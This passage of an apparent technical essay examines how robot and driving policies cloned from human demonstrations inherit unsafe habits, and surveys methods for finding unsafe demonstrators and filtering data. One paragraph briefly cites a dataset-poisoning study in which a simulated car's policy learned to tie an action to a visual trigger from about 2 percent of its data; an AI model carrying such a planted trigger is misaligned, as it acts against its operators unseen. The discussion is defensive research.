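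Among new drivers, the differences look larger. *Variability in Crash/Near-Crash Risk Among Novice Drivers* (Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues, 2014) followed 42 teenagers for 18 months and used k-means clustering to divide them into three groups by their rate of crashes and near-crashes. The groups averaged 21.8, 8.3 and 2.1 events per 10,000 kilometres. The middle group improved with experience, but the high-risk group did not. Personality questionnaires did not distinguish the groups.

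The ratio between the highest and lowest groups is about ten to one, as in our example. At those rates, roughly 1,000 kilometres of a high-risk teenager's driving would multiply the odds by 20, and recording that much is feasible. But the researchers formed the groups from the same events they used to compare them, so luck probably exaggerates the gap. They could also identify near-crashes from video, whereas a model trained on unlabelled recordings would have to learn that near-crashes matter.

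### Hard braking as a precursor

If violations are too rare to count, a developer could count a more common event that tends to precede them. Hard braking is the usual choice for cars because a speed sensor can detect it. If careful people brake hard in 10 percent of episodes and unsafe people in 20 percent, each episode from an unsafe person contributes 0.044 nats of evidence on average. Multiplying the odds by 20 then takes about 67 episodes, compared with 210 when counting a rare violation that unsafe people commit ten times as often.

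This works only to the extent that the precursor indicates danger. Suppose 200 people in our population of 1,000 brake hard often, including 40 of the 50 unsafe ones. Recording more episodes would eventually identify all 200, but only a fifth of them would be unsafe, however much braking data we collected.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions for using a lesser event as a stand-in for crashes. The event must have similar causes to crashes, and its frequency must be strongly correlated with theirs. The researchers tested the second condition using ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia and hard-braking data from phones connected to cars. Roads with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, after adjusting for road type, ramps and number of lanes. Hard braking also appeared on 18 times as many stretches of road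 as crashes did.

But that result ranks roads rather than drivers. At one of the most dangerous places in the data, a junction of two busy Californian freeways, vehicles joining and leaving have about 100 metres to cross each other's paths. Hard braking there is more than 70 times as frequent as the state's freeway average, so someone who commutes through it could look reckless compared with someone who doesn't. In *The Harsh Truth* (2026), which covers 3.4 million harsh driving events in Milan, the strongest predictors of harsh braking on a stretch of road were its length and the amount of traffic.

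Evidence about individual drivers is more mixed. *Do elevated gravitational force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes* studied 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia and found a correlation of 0.60 between the rate of hard manoeuvres and the rate of crashes and near-crashes. A model based on the past month's manoeuvres predicted the next month's events with an AUC of 0.76. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case with an event than to one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

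*Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) found a much smaller benefit among 3,440 SHRP 2 drivers, of whom 810 had at least one crash. A model using age, driving history, questionnaires and similar information reached an AUC of 0.742. Adding the rates of hard braking, acceleration and cornering raised it only to 0.752. Engström and colleagues also had less success predicting crashes alone than crashes and near-crashes together. Near-crashes may be easier to predict partly because the same sudden manoeuvre can count as both a near-crash and hard braking.

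The result also depends on what counts as hard. In Mao and colleagues' data, a threshold of 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) produced millions of events, many of them probably ordinary stops at traffic lights. At 0.65 g only a few thousand remained, so the precursor had become rare too. The correlation with crashes was highest between these two thresholds. Definitions of a near-crash also vary, and *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that different criteria yield different counts from the same recordings.

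Mao and colleagues then tried to identify the riskiest 1 percent of drivers, or 34 people. The model without braking data picked 23 who had crashed. The model with braking data picked 22 when tuned for the best AUC and 29 when tuned for the top 1 percent. The researchers appear to have tuned and scored that last version on the same drivers, so its advantage may be overstated. They explain the AUC-tuned model's result by arguing that tuning for overall performance makes a model less accurate on extreme cases, which applies equally to maximum likelihood.

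Precursors can also make an unsafe demonstrator look safer than a safe one. A driver who rolls through stop signs brakes less than one who stops, and a driver who never notices a pedestrian doesn't brake at all. For robots, the obvious equivalent is a spike in contact force, but the Maniformer team's measurements showed that these spikes depend heavily on the control system. A precursor validated for one kind of accident, on one kind of equipment, may not be valid for another.

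### What a clone learns from a rare act

In our population, the pooled rate is 1.45 violations per 1,000 episodes, so a network that almost never committed one would fit the recordings nearly as well as one that matched the rate exactly. Ordinary testing probably wouldn't reveal the difference. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* gave each policy 100 attempts, and a clone that matched the pooled rate would have an 86 percent chance of completing them all without a violation. A tester would need about 2,060 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

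A cloned policy learns how often demonstrators take an action in each state, and an action that is rare overall can be the usual one in a particular state. If 20 of 50,000 recorded episodes involve a light turning amber on a wet road at night, and the driver accelerates through in 15 of them, those 15 add only 0.3 per 1,000 to the overall rate of unsafe behaviour. But a network that can recognise the situation would accelerate 75 percent of the time when it arose.

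Networks can learn such connections from little data. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot policy trained on one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions replayed recorded movements almost exactly. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulated car learned to link an action to a distinctive visual cue from about 2 percent of its data, and its average score barely changed.

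Removing the unsafe people may leave most of the violations in the data. In the example, careful people commit about two-thirds of the violations because there are so many more of them. Excluding exactly the 50 unsafe people would lower the pooled violation rate from 1.45 to 1 per 1,000. If violations can be recognised, it would be better to delete the 70 or so recorded episodes that contain one, whoever was driving. Identifying unsafe people is more useful when they also have other unsafe habits that nobody has thought to look for.

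## When unsafe behaviour goes with skill or is shared by most people

If most people have an unsafe habit, it appears throughout the recordings, and a model can easily separate those who have it from those who don't. But the model may copy the wrong group. ILEED, which estimates each person's expertise while learning a policy, can mistakenly treat the majority's habit as the standard. It can also give extra weight to an unsafe act because skilled people do it.

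### Six drivers who roll and four who stop

Suppose a dataset has the same number of approaches to a stop sign from each of ten drivers. Six roll through 95 percent of the time, and four stop 95 percent of the time. If ILEED's best policy is always to roll, a driver with expertise ρ follows it with probability ρ and otherwise picks at random between rolling and stopping. That driver rolls with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so an expertise of 0.9 fits the six exactly. The other four roll only 5 percent of the time, but expertise can't fall below zero, so the model can't fit a rate below 50 percent. The closest fit gives them an expertise of zero and treats their stops as random.

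On this account, the average log-likelihood per approach is

0.6 × (0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) + 0.4 × ln 0.5 = −0.40

If the best policy always stops, the two groups change places and the average is

0.4 × (0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) + 0.6 × ln 0.5 = −0.50

The first account fits better, so training favours it. Even with ten approaches per driver, the recordings would typically be about 20,000 times as likely under the first account as under the second, and more data would widen the gap. A plain clone of these drivers would roll 59 percent of the time, while ILEED's policy would roll at least 95 percent of the time (any rate from 95 to 100 percent fits equally well).

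The larger group does not always outweigh the smaller one, because how regularly each group behaves also matters. The four careful drivers would outweigh the other six if those six rolled less than about 88 percent of the time. But habits tend to be regular, so this exception offers little protection.

Methods that infer people's goals have a similar weakness. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that maximum likelihood tends to assign a high reward to whatever people do often, even when it isn't the best choice.

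A crowd-worker model that allows negative reliability would fit equally well under either account, with one group's reliability at 0.9 and the other's at −0.9. It would no longer treat the careful drivers as noise, but the usual assumption that workers beat chance on average would still lead it to select rolling. LEOS-IL learns one good and one bad policy, and would use an expert's answers to choose between them.

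### Four experts who roll and six novices who stop

Real recordings cover much more than stop signs. Suppose a model that gives each driver one expertise value, ρ, has already fixed those values using thousands of other moments, such as merging, parking and keeping to a lane. Four drivers are experts (ρ = 0.9) who roll through stop signs 95 percent of the time, and six are novices (ρ = 0.5) who stop 75 percent of the time.

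A plain clone rolls 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 53 percent of the time. In ILEED's model, experts roll with probability 0.9p + 0.05 and novices with probability 0.5p + 0.25, where p is the probability that the best policy rolls. The recordings are most likely when p is 0.71. Weighting by skill has made the policy less safe because, in the model, chance accounts for half of what novices do but only a tenth of what experts do.

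ILEED can also let expertise vary by state, so that good drivers can be bad at stop signs. But estimating expertise separately at the stop sign still means treating one group there as noise. The model fits better with rolling as the best action (average log-likelihood −0.50) than with stopping (−0.61), because the novices are less regular than the experts. The policy now rolls at least 95 percent of the time, which is worse than with a single value per driver.

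| Method | Novices stop 75% of the time | Novices stop 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 53% | 41% |
| One expertise value per driver | 71% | 56% |
| Separate expertise at stop signs | 95–100% | 0–5% |

*Share of stop signs that the learned policy rolls through, when four experts roll 95 percent of the time.*

State-dependent expertise helps if the careful drivers are numerous and consistent enough to set the standard at the stop sign. In this example, the novices would have to stop more than about 88 percent of the time. Estimating expertise separately for each state prevents skill at parking from counting as skill at stop signs, but it doesn't help when the careful drivers are a minority.

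The separation may also be incomplete. Beliaev and colleagues' guarantee for ILEED requires different states to draw on overlapping skills, so a driver's estimated expertise at a stop sign depends partly on how they drive elsewhere. If stopping at a line draws on the same hidden skills as parking and merging, drivers who are expert at those will appear expert at stopping too.

### Skill and crashes on real roads

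*On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974) examines whether unusually skilled drivers are safer on ordinary roads. It compares the records of people in three states who held national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. In every state, the race drivers had more crashes per driver. They also had more speeding, other moving and non-moving violations.

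Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, notes that the race drivers reported driving further than the comparison group, but that further analysis found this explained only part of the difference. The study also does not show that skill causes crashes, since racing may attract people who already take risks. A model trained to imitate skilled drivers will copy their risky habits whether or not the skill produced them.

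Evans distinguishes what a driver can do (performance) from what the driver chooses to do (behaviour). Drivers on ordinary roads choose how difficult their driving is, so they can use extra skill to go faster or overtake in smaller gaps. Similarly, Evans found that antilock brakes, which perform impressively on test tracks, were associated with a large increase in the risk of rolling over.

There is also good evidence that skill and safety can go together. Among bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki, crash rates correlated strongly with the results of performance tests, and remained stable over long periods between 1947 and 1973. Evans attributes the contrast to the drivers' timetable, which kept them from using their skill to go faster. If he is right, a ranking by skill is more likely to match a ranking by safety when demonstrators work at a fixed pace, as a robot operator on a set cycle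 might, than when they are paid by the piece.

Caution can also accompany a lack of ability. Evans warns that slow drivers may have high crash rates because of the poor eyesight or fatigue that made them slow down. A developer who compared drivers' speeds with their crash records could wrongly conclude that slowing down is dangerous.

### Habits that most drivers share

Driving at a normal and even legal speed can carry avoidable risk. Before 1974, the limit on rural interstate highways in the United States was mostly 70 miles per hour, and the average speed was 63.4. In response to the oil embargo, Congress lowered the limit to 55. The average speed fell to 57.6, still above the new limit, and deaths per kilometre travelled fell by 34 percent in a year.

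The embargo changed other things too, such as how much people travelled. But Evans reports that, in data from speed-limit changes in Sweden, the risk of a fatal crash rose with about the fourth power of average speed. Applied to the American figures, this predicts

(57.6 / 63.4)⁴ ≈ 0.68

or a fall of 32 percent, close to what happened. A policy cloned from drivers in 1973 would have driven at about 63 miles per hour. No comparison of those drivers with one another would have shown that everyone would be safer at 58.

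Full stops are rarer still, if Ashok Elluswamy's figure of 0.5 percent is right. About five in a thousand recorded approaches would show a complete stop, too few to influence any method that follows the majority. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk also stressed data quality and said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. But choosing better drivers won't help at stop signs if they roll through them too.

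Some people would dispute that every rolling stop is a fault. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, reported before the release of version 12 that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits that bend traffic rules, such as creeping forward at stop signs. To decide, the officials would need evidence about crashes and a view on how much risk is acceptable, neither of which they can get from counting how many drivers do it.

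### Successful robots that break safety rules

Task success is another common measure of skill, and in *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well it tracks safety in robots. They built 200 simulated household tasks with written safety rules. For example, a robot has to put the lid on a container before moving it, or fetch an object from a crowded table without knocking anything over. Software continuously checks the rules against the simulator's record of positions and contacts but lets the attempt continue after a violation, so every attempt is judged separately on success and safety.

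The researchers tested general-purpose robot policies, which act on camera images and written instructions, after fine-tuning on the benchmark's demonstrations. The share of successful attempts that broke a safety rule ranged from 6 to 21 percent across policies. The two most successful policies, π0 and π0.5, completed 32.0 and 31.8 percent of the tasks, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8 percent of its attempts and π0.5 in 17.5 percent. Choosing between them by success rate would therefore give no reason to prefer the safer one.

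Counting violations alone can mislead in the opposite direction. Before fine-tuning, the policies completed almost no tasks but avoided violations in 78 to 83 percent of attempts, mostly because they often failed to touch any relevant object. Peng and colleagues separate the two effects with the formula

violation rate = share of attempts with contact × violation rate in those attempts

For π0.5, fine-tuning raised the share of attempts with contact from 41 to 84 percent and lowered the violation rate in those attempts from 54 to 21 percent. The overall violation rate fell less, from 22.3 to 17.5 percent. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, the overall rate more than doubled, from 16.8 to 37.3 percent, even though the rate in attempts with contact fell. A ranking of human demonstrators would also need to account for how often each one makes contact, or an operator who avoided difficult tasks would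 look safer than one who attempted them.

The fine-tuned policies that completed more tasks safely also had fewer violations per attempt with contact. This suggests that skill and safety can improve together, though the comparison is partly circular because safe completion already includes safety. The researchers designed the tasks so that a robot could succeed unsafely, so the rates are little evidence of how often robots would do so in an ordinary kitchen.

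All 8,000 training demonstrations completed their tasks without breaking a rule, yet the fine-tuned policies still broke a rule in 21 to 42 percent of the attempts in which they touched a relevant object. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not eliminate these violations. So a clone might still behave unsafely even if a developer could exclude every unsafe demonstrator.

### What people want and how well they pursue it

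Two people can take the same risk for different reasons. Suppose Anna and Ben can each save three seconds by rolling through a stop sign, and the true chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000. Anna would accept a delay of a million seconds, about 12 days, to avoid a crash, but she believes the chance is only 1 in a million. Ben knows the true chance, but he would accept a delay of only 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours. Each of them therefore considers the risk as bad as a one-second delay, which is less than the three seconds saved, so both roll.

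If a hedge hides the crossing road and quadruples the risk, Anna and Ben both judge the risk to be as bad as losing four seconds, so they stop. As long as Anna underestimates every risk tenfold, she and Ben will act identically at every junction. Yet only Anna is making a mistake by her own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

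π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann rule out any shortage of data by supposing that the observer knows the policy π perfectly. Even then, any reward function R is compatible with π, because there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. For example, a driver who rolls through every stop sign might value safety above everything else but be very bad at achieving it.

A machine meant to serve someone's goals could therefore serve them very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the machine does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function. The person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so it can't rule out that one.

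The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of p and R that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. They then construct three absurd pairs that are hardly more complex than that minimum:

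| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise | Always does what they least want |

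*Three simple explanations that fit any behaviour, from Armstrong and Mindermann.*

A sensible explanation is probably more complex than these. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects the person in each kind of situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture and support it with examples, not a proof.

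The conclusion also has support beyond the conjecture. Every sensible pair (p, R) has an opposite, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the reverse of R and plans in reverse, where −p(R) = p(−R). Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and reversing p and R takes only a few extra lines of code. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish someone's goals from their exact opposites. LEOS-IL's label swap and the missing sign in crowd-worker models have the same structure.

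One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but a language built that way would already contain the answer. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that the absurd explanations remain about as simple by that measure.

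They conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation can't supply these. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share many such assumptions. ILEED also relies on one, that all the demonstrators aim at the same policy, which is why it rated the careful minority as incompetent.

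### Assumptions about error

One way round the theorem is to assume that people make random errors in pursuing their own goals. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimate each person's goals and expertise together. They assume, as in IRLEED, that people choose an action more often the more they value it, and that less randomness means higher expertise. In simulations, their estimates had errors about a hundred times smaller, on average, than those of methods that started from wrong assumptions about a person's goals and skill.

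Carreno-Medrano and colleagues define expertise as the ability to choose actions that suit a person's own objective, so people with unusual aims can still count as experts. They point out that methods with a single standard of expert behaviour may label people with different strategies as novices, as ILEED did with the four careful drivers. Under their definition, the drivers who reliably stop and the drivers who reliably roll are equally expert but want different things. This describes the drivers more fairly but does not settle which ones to copy. The definition would also classify Anna's consistent misjudgement as a preference for taking risks.

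Kim and colleagues use outside information about each demonstrator instead of modelling the demonstrators' errors. Someone has to state an upper limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. If the demonstrators are varied enough and the limits are correct and tight enough, this can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to acting optimally.

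The result then depends on the declarations. Suppose the only decision is whether to stop or roll through, and stopping is worth 1 and rolling through is worth 0. A driver who rolls through 95 percent of the time falls short of the best score by 0.95. If someone declares that this driver is within 0.1 of the best, perhaps because the driver is skilled at everything else, the method will rule out the true reward.

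A third approach is to learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans and then used it to infer the demonstrator's goals. They tested this on simulated people in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident. The overconfident ones took the shortest route past dangerous squares because they underestimated the chance of slipping into them.

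Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning a demonstrator's biases without any assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two assumptions. The first was that the demonstrator's goals are known for some tasks, and they began by training the network on 7,000 such tasks. The second was that people are close to rational, so they started the network as a rational planner and then adapted it to the demonstrator.

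| Assumption about the demonstrator | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Biases learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, starting from rationality | 86.4% |
| Biases learned with no starting point | 2.6% |

*Reward from acting on the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum, averaged over twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, from Shah and colleagues.*

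Without rationality as a starting point, the method learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it predicted their actions better. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.8 percent of the overconfident demonstrators' actions, compared with 63.7 percent for the version that started from rationality. As the theorem implies, accurate predictions of behaviour are not evidence that a model has identified the goals behind it. Developers who compared the two versions by how well they predicted held-out recordings would have chosen the wrong one.

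Even the successful versions relied on a neural network that plans only approximately, and this lost more reward than learning the biases gained. For perfectly rational demonstrators, an exact planner obtained 98.1 percent of the maximum reward, while the two learned versions obtained about 87 and 88 percent. The scores may also be weak evidence that a method has learned a demonstrator's attitude to danger. Shah and colleagues suggest that a method can do well by working out where the demonstrator was heading, and an overconfident person heads for the same place as a careful one.

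If we know what kind of error people make, their mistakes can help us infer their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger one, so we can infer their preference from the direction they move.

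### Incompetence or risk-taking

Rolling through a stop sign is equally dangerous whatever the reason, so a developer can decide whether to copy Anna and Ben there without knowing why they do it. The reason matters for the rest of their recordings. If Anna misjudges only crossing traffic, a developer could drop her recordings at junctions and keep her motorway driving. Ben cares little about avoiding crashes, which would probably affect how he overtakes, how closely he follows and how fast he drives in the rain, even if none of those recordings contains an obvious violation.

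The regularity of a demonstrator's unsafe behaviour is weak evidence of its cause. Erratic behaviour suggests a lack of skill, but a steady habit could come from a consistent mistake as easily as from a willingness to take risks.

Change over time gives better evidence, since mistakes tend to fade with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer the goals of someone still learning to achieve them. They prove that the observer can succeed for some combinations of learner and method, and that no such guarantee is possible for others. Among the newly licensed teenagers in Virginia, the middle group improved with experience but the high-risk group didn't, which suggests that the high-risk group's crashes had a more lasting cause than inexperience.

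Practice can also make behaviour less safe. New drivers often stop fully because an instructor taught them to, then begin rolling through stops after nothing bad has happened. An observer who assumes that practice brings people's behaviour closer to what they want would conclude that these drivers always wanted to roll. But the drivers may think the risk is negligible only because they have had too few crashes to learn from, which would put them in Anna's position.

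A more direct check is to observe people when their goal is known, as in the first of Shah and colleagues' two versions. Nearly everyone who takes a driving test wants to pass it. A driver who stops fully during the test but rolls through stop signs on the way home can stop and has chosen not to. This is Evans's distinction between performance and behaviour, and measuring both requires recordings made under different conditions. The check would not separate Anna from Ben, because both know how to stop. To tell them apart, someone could give them the true crash rate and see whether either changes. If Anna starts stopping and Ben doesn't, most people would conclude that only she had been mistaken.

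Armstrong and Mindermann would point out that even this conclusion assumes that people's informed choices reflect what they want better than their uninformed ones do. They make a similar point about Alice, a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose it to flatter her opponent but have misread his hand. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows his cards, but only because we already assume a good deal about how people act on what they know.

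## Adding labels, outcomes or trusted demonstrations

A developer can't determine from recordings of Anna and Ben alone whether a policy should copy their rolling stops, so someone has to supply more information. Judging skill requires extra information too. *Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls estimating expertise without any external label ill-posed, because behaviour varies so much between people and between one person's attempts. The extra information can be fairly easy to get, such as grades for some of the recordings, the results of test runs, or a few demonstrations that someone has checked. But most methods that use it were designed to raise success rates, and a policy can succeed more often while keeping an unsafe habit.

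### Grades, test runs and a checked sample

Learning to Discern starts from demonstrations that someone has graded good, okay or bad. It cuts them into short segments and notes how far into the demonstration each moment falls, since the same movement can be right early in a task and wrong later. It then trains a network on pairs of segments to score the one from the better-graded demonstration higher. A new demonstration's rank depends on how many of its segments score like good ones. Given grades for half of robomimic's 300 Square demonstrations, the method found 43 of the 50 good ones in the other half, which came from the same six operators.

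Demo-SCORE, a method from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), doesn't use grades. It trains a clone on everyone's demonstrations, runs it and records which runs succeed. A small classifier learns from these runs to predict success from the robot's state, and the method discards demonstrations whose average predicted chance of success is too low. On a simulated peg task that mixed human and scripted demonstrations, this raised the clone's success rate from 79.9 to 94.4 percent. Demo-SCORE discarded 16 to 67 percent of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. On a real robot, it tended to discard recordings in which the operator had gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap, which had worked for the operators but which the clone couldn't do reliably.

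Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how much each demonstration affects the clone's results. Let J be the clone's expected result, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −1, and give demonstration ξ a little extra weight ε in the cloning loss. The demonstration's influence is

Ψ(ξ) = dJ/dε

Retraining the clone for every demonstration would take too long, so CUPID uses 25 to 100 test runs to estimate how giving a demonstration slightly more weight in training would change the clone's performance. For each action in a run, it calculates how much more likely the extra weight would have made that action. It adds up these effects and multiplies the total by the run's result, so a demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative score.

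CUPID shows that selecting demonstrations by outcome can help even when most of them show an unreliable strategy. In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin in two-thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and repositioned it first in the rest. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The clone trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time, but clones trained on the demonstrations that CUPID selected succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials.

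RoboDrop, which Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDrop*, describe, needs a small set of demonstrations that someone has checked. Training on one recorded moment nudges the network's weights in some direction, and the nudge either helps or hurts its predictions on the checked set. For a small step of size η, the loss on the checked set changes by about

−η ⟨g_checked, g⟩

where g is the gradient from the recorded moment and g_checked is the gradient from the checked set. RoboDrop scores each moment by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, then averages the scores over the recording. It takes g_checked only from the ten checked moments that look most similar, because a good action while reaching for a cup may be a bad one while putting it down. On four real-robot tasks, where less skilled operators had supplied a fifth of the recordings, filtering raised average success from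 35.0 to 67.5 percent.

### Why a rolling stop passes

None of these methods would reliably remove rolling stops if used as intended. Someone grading recordings for execution might well prefer a smooth roll to a jerky stop. Xu and colleagues measure quality by operators' proficiency, and a proficient driver may roll. If a run counts as a success whenever the car gets across the junction, nearly every run succeeds, and Demo-SCORE has almost no failures to learn from. CUPID has the same problem, because if every run succeeds, J stays at 1 whatever weight a demonstration gets, so all the true influences are zero and the estimates are only noise. A time limit would make matters worse, since most of the failed runs would be ones in which the car stopped.

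The same calculations could be used for safety if developers changed what counts as good. Graders could judge risk instead of execution, and the checked set could come from drivers who stop. With CUPID, developers could score any run in which the car rolled as −1. With six drivers who roll and four who stop, a plain clone rolls 59 percent of the time, so 100 test runs would contain about 59 failures to trace back to the rolling drivers. For robots, automatic rule checks like those of Peng and colleagues could score the runs.

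Rare violations are harder to detect because 100 test runs will usually contain none. Runs with a violation that nobody anticipated will also count as successes.

### A few recordings marked as unsafe

Marking a whole recording as unsafe is often easier than identifying which actions made it so. Accident reports and red-light cameras already provide such labels. A developer might have 50 recordings marked unsafe and a much larger unlabelled collection of both safe and unsafe driving. Learning from examples of one class plus an unlabelled mixture is called positive-unlabelled learning, even when the labelled examples are the bad ones, as they are here.

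Simply treating the unlabelled recordings as safe would mislabel the unsafe ones among them, but the resulting classifier can still rank acts correctly. Let d_bad and d_safe be the frequencies of an act in unsafe and safe driving, and let η be the unsafe share of the unlabelled data. The act's frequency in the unlabelled data is then

d_U = η d_bad + (1 − η) d_safe

An ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of marked and unlabelled data gives an act a probability of d_bad / (d_bad + d_U) of coming from the marked set. With η = 0.2, this is 0.83 for an act that occurs only in unsafe driving, 0.5 for one equally common in safe and unsafe driving, and 0 for one that occurs only in safe driving. These values rank acts correctly by their probability of being unsafe, but converting them into those probabilities requires knowing η.

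This approach depends on the marked recordings being typical of the unsafe driving in the collection. If only crashes are marked, and most of them involve tailgating, rolling stops will look safe.

SafeDICE (2023) uses marked and unlabelled recordings to estimate how often the safe policy visits each state and takes each action, then clones the recordings with weights that match those estimates. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) instead trains a network ĉ(s, a) to give every state–action pair a cost between 0 and 1, without labels for individual actions.

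The first step is to draw two bags of K recordings each, one from the marked set and one from the unlabelled set. The marked bag contains only unsafe recordings. If a share α of the unlabelled recordings are safe, the chance that the unlabelled bag contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − α)^K

With α = 0.3, this is 30 percent for a bag of one, 94 percent for a bag of eight and 99.7 percent for a bag of 16. We can be more confident that the marked bag is worse when the bags are larger.

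Next, the method scores each bag by the average total cost of its recordings, with later costs counting slightly less:

S = (1/K) Σ_τ Σₜ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ)

It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

−log σ(S_marked − S_unlabelled)

where σ is the same squeezing function as in ILEED. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Motorway driving that is equally common in both bags adds the same amount to each, so the network gains nothing by calling it costly. It gains by putting a high cost on acts that are commoner in the marked recordings, such as rolling. For the same reason, if most of the marked trips took place at night, driving in the dark will look costly too.

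Finally, SafeMIL clones the unlabelled recordings, giving recording τ the weight

w(τ) = exp(−C(τ)/β)

where C(τ) is its total estimated cost and β sets how harsh the weighting is. With β = 1, a trip with five rolls that cost 0.9 each gets a weight of 0.011, against 1 for a trip that cost nothing.

The method compares short pieces of recordings to save computing time. A piece of a marked trip may be entirely safe, but with enough pieces in each bag, the marked bag should still be less safe on average. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, larger bags made the policy safer up to a point. With 128 pieces per bag, pieces of one, five and ten steps gave similar results.

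Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks with 50 marked and 200 unlabelled recordings. It produced safer policies than all four alternatives on the three tasks with speed limits, without losing reward. On the three navigation tasks, it was clearly safer in one and roughly level with the best alternatives in the other two.

The same team's next method deals with recordings that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, point out that SafeDICE assumes only the two extremes, and found that it did little better than plain cloning on most of their tasks. OSIL learns a cost in a similar way and then estimates the long-run cost Q of following a policy from the start of a run. It trains the policy to minimise

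−E[log π(a | s)] + αE[Q(s₀, π(s₀))]

The first term is ordinary cloning and the second penalises expected future costs. (Here α is the penalty weight, not the share of safe recordings.) SafeMIL can only choose among recorded behaviour, whereas OSIL can depart from it to lower the predicted cost, for example by braking before the car reaches a dangerous position. However, a mistaken prediction can lead the policy somewhere no demonstrator went. On one navigation task, OSIL became gradually less safe as the number of marked recordings fell from 50 to five, but it remained ahead of the alternatives.

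Even 50 marked recordings may be hard to find. At the earlier example's rate of 1.45 violations per 1,000 episodes, someone would have to watch about 34,500 randomly chosen episodes. When nearly everyone shares a habit, marked recordings are easy to find but hard to distinguish from unlabelled ones. If only 0.5 percent of drivers stop fully, a bag of 128 single approaches has just a 47 percent chance of containing even one full stop, and the marked and unlabelled bags look almost identical. The developer would do better to mark the few people who stop.

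### Copying fast drivers where careful drivers also go

A developer might have one set of recordings that are safe but slow and another that are fast but sometimes unsafe. Cloning only the safe set gives a slow policy, cloning only the fast set copies its risks, and pooling them averages the two. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) propose a method of the same name that copies the fast set but allows only what also occurs in the safe set.

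Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and let d_P and d_S be the same shares for the high performers and the safe demonstrators. DexDICE looks for the d that minimises

KL(d ‖ d_P), subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also requires that some policy could actually produce d, so that the car can't appear beyond a junction without having driven there.

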